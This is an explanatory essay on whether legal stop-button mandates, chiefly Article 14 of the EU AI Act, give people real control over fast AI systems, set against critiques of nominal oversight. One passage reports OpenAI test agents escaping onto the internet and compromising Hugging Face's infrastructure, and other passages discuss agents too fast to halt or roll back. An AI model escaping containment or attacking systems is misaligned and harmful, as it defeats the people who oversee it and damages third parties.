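# Do stop-button requirements give people real control over fast AI systems?

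## What the law requires when it asks for a stop button

A stop mandate is a legal rule that requires the makers of an AI system to give people a way to interrupt it while it runs. The best-known one is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter requirements for more dangerous systems. Korea and Vietnam also have laws on halting AI systems, and members of the US Congress have proposed a kill-switch law. These rules require less than the phrase "stop button" suggests. Lawyers, engineers and safety researchers disagree about what they achieve, mainly because many AI systems now act faster than a person can follow.

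Most of the terms come from the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* prints the main definitions alongside the text. A *provider* is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation or person that uses the system professionally. If an employer runs software it bought from another firm to screen job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A *high-risk AI system* is one whose use or product class is subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples.

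*Human oversight* means that a person, the *overseer*, monitors a running AI system and can override it, interrupt it or decline to use it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes this from a role it is often confused with, in which the system cannot produce a decision until a person contributes something. A system under oversight runs by default, and the overseer can step in to change or block what it does. If the overseer stops paying attention, the system carries on, whereas a system that needs a person's input would be held up. Oversight in the legal sense also requires that the overseer be prepared and able to step in.

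An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, distinguishes agents from chatbots by this access to tools. For example, an agent can delete a file, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as the systems are in use. The paragraph sets no response time, test or failure rate for "effectively". But a button that nobody could press before the damage was complete would be hard to reconcile with the requirement.

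Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight therefore supplements other safeguards, and a system whose basic safety depended on a person pressing stop quickly would probably already fall short of those other requirements.

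Under paragraph 3, the proportionality clause, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Greater autonomy calls for more oversight, but a provider can also cite the context of use to justify less. The provider may build measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider might therefore meet part of the duty with an instruction, such as one telling the deployer to keep a trained person at the screen.

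Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it.

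Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, using a stop button "or a similar procedure" that leaves the system halted "in a safe state". The button is only an example, and withdrawing a system's login credentials might well count as a similar procedure. Because the overseer must be able to intervene *or* interrupt, some providers will argue that a means of adjusting the system is enough. They also have room to argue over how far the requirement applies, since paragraph 4 requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not define a safe state, which is a serious omission for an agent stopped halfway through a task.

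However, Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports reading Article 14 as requiring that the overseer have a real choice. The passages that Perez quotes describe built-in limits that the system cannot override itself, and an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

Paragraph 5 sets a different rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Article 14 requires a gate only for this class of system and allows others to run until someone stops them.

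### Who builds the stop and who uses it

The provider of a high-risk system must supply the stop button. Before marketing the system, the provider must also assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them to the deployer in the instructions for use. Perez finds these two duties limited because they apply before deployment and the only technical measure they mention is for helping people interpret the system's outputs.

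Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale.

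An overseer presses stop to interrupt a running process, perhaps within seconds, while a deployer suspends use by deciding as an organisation to stop relying on the product, perhaps after a meeting. The Act sets out when a deployer must suspend use, but not when an overseer must press stop. Suppose recruitment software starts rejecting every applicant over fifty. The overseer must have the means to halt it, but Article 14 doesn't oblige her to do so or specify what she would need to see first. The employer must suspend use once it has reason to consider the risk real. Until then, it must decide for itself who orders a stop, on what evidence and how quickly. That may be tolerable in recruitment, since someone can reopen the rejected applications the next morning. But the same wording covers AI in critical infrastructure, where a wrong action may take effect before anyone has read the alert.

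Public authorities cannot make up for this, because the Act gives none of them power over the stop button. They act through market regulation instead. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a non-compliant system dangerous must require the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it, within fifteen working days at most. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but the process is far too slow to serve as an emergency stop.

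### Systems outside Article 14, and systems not yet under it

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act classifies systems by use or product class, regardless of speed or autonomy. Many AI agents therefore fall outside it. Perez mentions agents that could liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem. The law firm Cooley's list of high-risk uses includes employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, but not office work or trading. The rules would cover an agent that a company uses to rank job applicants, but ordinarily not the same underlying model working on the company's code.

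Perez reports that in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of cyber capabilities escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's defences detected and stopped the break-in, but the company could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI took four days to work out that the agents were its own. No AI-specific law played any part in stopping them. Article 14 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not placed them on the market for a high-risk use.

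The Act gives the European Commission one power over the general-purpose models on which agents run. Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power again controls whether a model is available, and it gives nobody a way to interrupt a particular agent during a task.

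The duty has not yet begun for the systems that Article 14 does cover. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Providers of stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, and providers of AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices and toys must comply from 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully markets a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not materially change. Cooley adds that the Omnibus moved AI-enabled machinery out of most of the high-risk rules, so the requirements for a factory robot will come from separate machinery law.

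As a result, nobody can yet point to a record of Article 14 working or failing, so anyone arguing about its effects has to rely on experiments, accidents, and the oversight rules of other fields.

### The unfinished standards

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn a word like "effectively" into something an engineer can check. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

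So far one standard, EN 18286, has been issued in support of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As that title indicates, the standard covers how a provider organises its quality management, and it does not specify a stop button.

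The standard for human oversight has had a more complicated history. In December 2025 the Spanish AI regulator's interim guidance, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), still referred readers to prEN 18229-1, a single draft meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split that draft into three parts. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, all under development. Public consultation on Part 1 ran until 20 August 2026. The German standards institute, DIN, published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The oversight standard was therefore still a draft in October, and the Commission had yet to review it.

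The draft's table of contents, as listed by DIN, still shows that it at least raises the problem of speed, which Article 14 does not do explicitly. The part on risk management includes a clause on "Reaction timeframe" and another on "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Further clauses cover continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The table of contents does not show how much the standard will require of companies. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes its main audience as organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so deployers, who have to decide whether to press the stop button, may get less guidance.

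Outsiders have limited ways to influence the result. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 a copy. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well at the enquiry stage. The committee then holds the comments over for the next version, so a company could gain its presumption of compliance from a text with known objections unanswered. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work on 27 November 2026.

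### Korea, Vietnam and the wider count

Korean law lets government agencies request an "emergency shutdown" of AI technology and services from outside, a power that European law does not provide. Under Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request one when it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the Korean minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, whereas Europe requires providers to supply one. A Korean agency could therefore lawfully request a shutdown from a company that has not built the function. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body behind it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force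 since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI but adds no power to stop a running system. It allows the minister to order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides the responsibility more clearly than either. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report what happened. State agencies may also require suspension themselves when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez calls this the most complete allocation of stop responsibilities in any national law he examined. The law's weakness is that Article 12 applies only after a serious incident has occurred, so it does not help an overseer who sees trouble coming. A transitional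 rule lets the authorities halt older systems that pose a risk of serious harm, but only during a grace period of twelve to eighteen months.

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He looked for binding provisions that let public authorities order a halt, require private parties to carry one out, or require systems to be built so that they can be halted. Seven instruments had at least one such provision. Only three of the seven, the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, blocking a flow of information or revoking a licence. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again.

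The totals depend on some choices about counting. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem; counting them as one would make the result seven out of twenty-eight. The survey also omits laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those include powers to halt. On the other hand, the seven include a Californian statute that requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, even though the system keeps running for everyone else. The figure of three depends less on these choices and is the relevant one for fast systems.

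### Four positions on the stop mandate

Critics of *nominal control* argue that these rules give a person formal authority to intervene without the time, information or means to change the outcome, and so make systems that no one can supervise look respectable. Others defend oversight duties as deterrents and sources of evidence. They say the duties make companies plan for failure and leave a record for courts and regulators, even if nobody ever presses the button. A third group values the button as a last resort, arguing that a halt that comes too late to prevent all harm can still prevent further harm. Advocates of measured performance want the law to set a result, such as a maximum time between the start of a harmful action and the end of its effects, and let engineers decide how to achieve it.

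## The case that stop mandates give only nominal control

The critics' main complaint is that people accept dangerous systems because someone is supposed to be able to stop them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A stop mandate relies on a person to catch the failures that other safeguards miss.
2. When an AI system is fast, that person cannot see what is going wrong, understand it and act in time.
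3. The requirement nevertheless makes the system acceptable to regulators, buyers and the public.
4. So a stop mandate can leave people worse protected than an open admission that no one is in control.

No single critic makes the whole argument in this form. Green (2022) made most of it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applying it to software that helps officials decide individual cases, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that people will struggle to have over AI agents.

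Admitting that no one is in control protects people only if somebody acts on the admission. An electricity company that knew nobody could halt its grid software in time might limit what the software can switch, or decide not to buy it. With a trained employee and a red button, the same company might skip those precautions. But if it would have bought the software and run it the same way without the button, the button does no harm and may do some good.

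### Failure, legitimation and blame

Critics often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that oversight fails is about performance, and it holds for a particular system if the overseer can rarely prevent much of the harm. It may be true of software that trades shares and false of software that ranks job applicants, so evidence from one task is not conclusive for another.

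The *legitimation effect* is the greater acceptance a system gains because people believe someone oversees it, whether or not the oversight works. The claim that oversight legitimates a system is therefore about people other than the overseer, and measuring an overseer's reaction time cannot show that it is true. For it to be true, some lawmakers, buyers or members of the public must accept a system that they would otherwise have refused, restricted or surrounded with better safeguards.

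*Oversight shifts blame* is a claim about what happens after an accident. It is true only if the overseer had no real control and blame or legal liability falls on the overseer instead of on those who designed or bought the system. Green argues more broadly that even reliable oversight would make vendors and agency leaders less accountable for their own decisions.

The critics' conclusion depends on their claims about failure and legitimation. Blame-shifting makes the problem worse, because a company that expects its employee to take the blame has less reason to fix the system, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

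A stop mandate can increase total harm if it makes AI systems seem acceptable to use but overseers often fail to stop them. Let N₀ be the number of systems in use without a mandate and N₁ the number with one. Let h be the average harm each system would do if nobody could stop it, and s the share of that harm that overseers prevent. Total harm is N₀h without the mandate and N₁h(1 − s) with it, so the mandate increases total harm if N₁/N₀ is greater than 1/(1 − s). For that to happen, use has to grow by more than about 11 per cent if overseers prevent a tenth of the harm, and more than double if they prevent half.

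This leaves out whatever good the systems do. It also assumes that companies keep their other safeguards. If companies relax those safeguards because a person is watching, h goes up and a smaller rise in use is enough. Nobody can measure the rise in use under Article 14 until its duties apply. Still, even if oversight sometimes works, the critics only have to show a legitimation effect large enough to outweigh whatever good the overseer does.

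### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give official guidance on it. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern American tools that predict risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
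|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any nominal human involvement can avoid the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
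| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

Green places the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act among the policies that require meaningful input, the strictest category. Those policies share some requirements: people must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too heavily. Article 14(4) includes all of these, and Green doubts each of them. American judges can already overrule risk scores, and in several jurisdictions they have often done so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations can lead people to trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. People still tend to defer to machines after training and explicit instructions to check.

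There are exceptions. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But Green reads the great majority of studies as finding the opposite.

Green's evidence makes a strong case that people are poor at correcting an algorithm's individual decisions, but a weaker case that they are poor at stopping a system in an emergency. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. That covers much of points (a) to (d) of Article 14(4), but not point (e), which is about interrupting the system. To improve on a risk score, a judge has to know which of its predictions are wrong. Someone who presses stop only has to recognise that something has gone badly wrong, and can work out the right answer later.

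Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms creates a false sense of security. Policymakers worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or inflexible, so they require a human to oversee it. Their worry then subsides, although the algorithm hasn't changed. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. Green responds that if an algorithm needs frequent overriding, its owners should improve it or stop using it.

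Courts have reasoned much as Northpointe did. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may not affect the sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the court's original worries about accuracy and due process still apply.

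*Loomis* is good evidence for the legitimation claim, because the court gave judges' discretion as a reason for allowing the tool. It is unclear whether the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS, but it would at least have had to address the tool's quality directly. The survey as a whole is weaker evidence. Green found the documents by searching for relevant laws, academic work and news, and included the American risk tools because they were controversial. The counts show what policymakers ask for, but not how many agencies adopted an algorithm because a human would oversee it.

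### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

A stop button can easily make its operator what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. After an accident, the operator can be blamed for not pressing the button. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it. *Liability sponge*, a term associated with Elish and her co-author Tim Hwang, emphasises the person who absorbs the blame.

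Green cites Elish's work and argues that oversight policies let governments and vendors promote an algorithm's strengths while playing down its role when the public objects. Austria's public employment service, for example, has praised the algorithm it uses to assess job seekers as objective and precise. In response to public concern, it has described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that a human must review.

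Green's main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said on national television that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, since they chose to use such a system. That seems right, but the detective is not purely a liability sponge, because the police had time to check the match and did not, as Green partly concedes.

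*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes cases in which the operators had much less of a chance. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials did not explain the system properly. The pilots had formal authority over the aircraft but not the information they needed to use it. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, which suggests that a thorough investigation can shift blame back to the manufacturer.

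For fast systems, the more relevant case is Tesla's driver-assistance software. US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, too late for any driver to take over usefully. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, often said that the company could not be at fault because its data showed that Autopilot was off at the moment of collision. Crootof and colleagues suspect that the handovers may have been meant to allow this defense, though the timing alone does not prove it. They explain that if accident law tends to blame whoever is driving, a manufacturer might be tempted to protect itself by handing over control at the last moment, even though that is the most dangerous time to do it.

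*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in systems with a human role are often outside that human's control, and warns lawmakers against unproductive "scapegoating".

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and Article 14 imposes none on the overseer personally. An overseer who misses a failure could still lose her job or face a civil claim, and the Act may make her easier to criticise. The Act is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An employee who has been warned about over-reliance and then misses a failure will look careless, even if the screen design made the failure almost impossible to spot.

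### An overseer without a defined job

Engineers have long drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues call the misuse of such lists the *MABA-MABA trap*, and the style of regulation that results "slap a human in it". Policymakers see that machines are good at repetition and people are good at context, and assume that putting the two together will combine their strengths. But the combination has its own problems. The person may lack training, the display may hide what matters, and the handover may go wrong.

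The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how operators with both the authority and the time to intervene can make things worse. Instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Acting on what they could see, the operators uncovered the core, which partly melted. A stop button has the same problem, because an overseer with a misleading screen may stop a healthy system or leave a failing one running.

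Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, carrying responsibility, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down. Some of these conflict. A person who is there to correct errors needs good information and enough time, while one who is there only to carry responsibility needs neither. Their article uses the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". This criticism applies less to the Act as adopted, since Article 14 states the purpose of oversight and lists what overseers must be able to do. But it does not specify when to press stop, which is the most important part of an emergency role.

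Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, reads Article 14 similarly. In her chapter on the article, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she groups the requirements of effective oversight under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A stop button meets only a small part of these requirements. It does not help the overseer understand the system, and it gives her little authority if her manager objects whenever she uses it.

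In an accompanying podcast, Fink says that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions that they have neither the understanding nor the time to influence, which sets them up for failure. She still thinks human oversight can work, and that it works best when its goals are clear and the tasks suit people. In her view, people are not good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can hear someone's side of a case. She also warns against treating human oversight as a reason to cut back on other safeguards. Such cuts would raise h in the arithmetic above, which could make a stop mandate harmful even if the number of systems in use never changed.

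The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto make a harsher criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). They argue that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop, and they fear that oversight may become an "empty shell". "Almost superhuman" is a fair description of the full list of abilities. However, the proportionality wording in Article 14(4) lets a provider respond to the criticism by asking less of the overseer, which would do little to address the scholars' concern.

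### From decision aids to fast agents

Most of this work is not about speed. Green's examples are judges, police officers and social workers, who may have hours or days to consider an algorithm's advice. Fink discusses public authorities from border control to tax administration, and the lack of time she mentions concerns how long an official has for a case. Schwemer and Koivisto cover the moderation of online content and automated decisions about individuals. Elish and Hwang write about automated aviation, where a crew may have minutes or only seconds to respond. Crootof and colleagues discuss speed in their passages on cars. They also note pressure to leave people out of high-frequency trading and cyber defence, where no law requires a human in the process.

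Gardhouse and colleagues argue that oversight is hard when agents "operate at superhuman speed and scale", often alongside other agents and subagents. In their view, Article 14(4) naively assumes both that overseers can make sense of an agent's behaviour while it is happening and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An overseer who can't make sense of the behaviour doesn't know when to press stop, and pressing it doesn't help if the system can't be halted.

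Their doubts about halting concern two tools, kill switches and rollbacks. A kill switch, as they describe it, shuts the system down when specified events occur, so somebody has to anticipate those events, and an agent working in unfamiliar conditions may do harm that nobody thought of. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, which may not exist if the agent has already done something irreversible. The objection to kill switches applies to an *automatic trip*, a stop that a measured condition triggers without waiting for a human decision. A person with a button can respond to something nobody predicted if she notices it, which is one of the better reasons for having a person there. The objection to Article 14 therefore rests mainly on legibility, because her ability to handle surprises is of little use if she can't follow what the agent is doing.

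Gardhouse and colleagues find further gaps in who must do what:

- Deployers are closest to the agent's work, but they have few duties to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. They must follow the instructions for use, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this extends to setting up complex oversight.
- A company that builds an agent on someone else's model needs detailed information about how the model behaves, and the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough.
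- The code of practice for developers of general-purpose models recognises loss of control as a risk but does not discuss emergency stops.

The claim about deployers is debatable. If a provider's instructions require a trained person at the screen, a deployer that doesn't provide one has not followed them, and regulators might well enforce that requirement. Enforcing anything more elaborate would be difficult, especially because companies buy agents so that nobody has to watch them. Gardhouse and colleagues also expect effective oversight to impose significant costs.

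The argument about fast agents extends the older one about decision aids but gives a different reason for failure. The officials in Green's research judge algorithms badly even with plenty of time, whereas an agent's overseer may have no time to judge at all. If Green is right, slowing an agent down would not be enough to make its overseer effective, which strengthens the critics' case. But Green's studies do not show that people miss gross malfunctions, such as an agent deleting thousands of files. Critics who cite this research against stop buttons need separate evidence about how quickly people notice such malfunctions.

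### What a human overseer changes in law

The legitimation claim is partly about law, so it can be checked against legal texts. A rule might not apply to a system because a person is involved, or the law might allow the system only if one is.

The AI Act gives the critics little support on the first possibility. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses depends only on the purpose the provider intends for it. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so recruitment software that filters job applications is covered whether or not a recruiter approves each result.

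A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) by showing that its system meets one of four conditions. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

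Human involvement can help show that a system's task is modest enough for the exemption. Software that sorts school applications by year group before staff assess them would probably qualify. But the European Commission states that adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough by itself. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work, even if an official makes the final decision. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing an agent into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

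One weakness is that providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, although authorities supervise them. Another is that the guidelines were issued as a draft. The European Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 22 of the GDPR comes much closer to what the critics describe. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for instance where national law permits such decisions, but these require safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, Green points out that, read literally, such laws let organisations avoid the protection through any nominal human involvement, which gives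 them an incentive to have someone rubber-stamp the decisions.

Suppose recruitment software rejects an applicant and a recruiter clicks "confirm" without opening the file. The software is still high-risk under the AI Act, but the employer can argue under the GDPR that a person made the decision. If the argument succeeds, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22, including the right to have a person review the case properly.

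European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap. In 2018 their joint working party advised that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the UK regulator gave the same advice in 2020. The Court of Justice went further in 2023 in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The lender therefore cannot necessarily escape Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. Using a token human reviewer to avoid the rule is now riskier, but it can still work because a rejected job applicant has no easy way of finding out how long the recruiter looked at the file.

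This is the clearest legal example of a person's presence making automation acceptable, but it does not involve a stop button. The recruiter must click before any rejection goes out, whereas an overseer under Article 14 does not normally have to approve each decision. A decision is probably still "solely" automated if someone could have stopped it but took no part in it. The GDPR therefore shows that European law can reward token human involvement, but it leaves open whether stop mandates do the same.

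Critics have a better case when they argue that the AI Act gives systems legitimacy by making oversight a condition of selling them. The Commission describes oversight as a necessary requirement for high-risk systems and expects the Act's approach to promote "trust and AI uptake in sensitive areas". A provider that meets all the requirements may sell its system and can tell customers that a trained person can stop it. Having that person should not excuse a system that fails the Act's other requirements, but a buyer may find it more reassuring than the rest of the technical file.

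A strict reading of the same condition would keep some systems off the market. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If Article 14 means what it appears to mean by "effectively overseen", a provider that admits nobody can stop its system in time is also admitting that it may not sell the system for a high-risk use. The mandate would then do what the critics want. Whether it does depends largely on what market surveillance authorities accept as proof. If they accept a button, a manual and a training certificate, systems that nobody can control will pass. Many of the fastest systems will fail if authorities instead require providers to demonstrate that an overseer can halt the system before it does serious harm.

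## The case for oversight duties as deterrents and sources of evidence

A stop-button requirement could make AI systems safer even if overseers rarely press the button in time. If a company neglects the planning that the rule requires and someone gets hurt, the company's records help a regulator or court prove the neglect. The risk of a penalty gives the company a reason to plan properly. This argument depends much less on the overseer's reaction time than on whether the authorities find and punish breaches.

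A stop that comes too late can still be useful to other people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone halts or corrects individual outputs, as a radiologist does when she fixes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers look at many cases over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. If a customer-service agent pays out a thousand wrong refunds before anyone reacts, real-time oversight has failed. If someone kept a record, developers can still find the fault and prevent more wrong refunds.

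### The records that the duties produce

The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with authority, so an inspector can ask who was on duty, what training they had and whether they were allowed to stop the system. If nobody in particular was responsible, the deployer has already broken the law.

The provider's technical file is the next piece of evidence. Annex IV of the AI Act requires it to contain the assessment of oversight measures and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a provider describes a working stop button, an authority can check whether any test supports the description. Under the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form for this file, which will save them money but may give investigators less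 evidence.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) describes these logs as evidence that claimants previously lacked.

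For most systems, however, Article 12 does not explicitly require the log to show what the overseer saw or did. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who checked each match. To judge a stop button, an investigator would want to know when the harmful action began, when an alert reached the screen, when the overseer pressed stop and when the last effects ended. Those times would give the *stop latency*, the time from the start of a harmful action until its effects end. A provider could probably comply with Article 12 without recording all of them.

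AI agents make the evidence harder to assemble. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that work across an applicant database, a calendar, an email service and internal staff records. Several companies may run these systems. Each provider or deployer has to keep only the logs it controls, and Article 19 does not require anyone to combine them.

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of this duty. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty applies only to providers (Latham & Watkins,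 *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system probably caused it, and at most fifteen days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

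While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for stop mandates because a provider that rushed out a fix could otherwise destroy the best evidence of why the stop failed. It applies to changes made during an investigation, so it should not discourage anyone from pressing stop.

The reporting duty does not cover near misses, so a provider does not have to report that an overseer halted an agent before it did serious harm. Regulators will therefore hear about failed stops much more often than successful ones, and anyone who judges stop mandates by incident reports alone will underrate the mandates.

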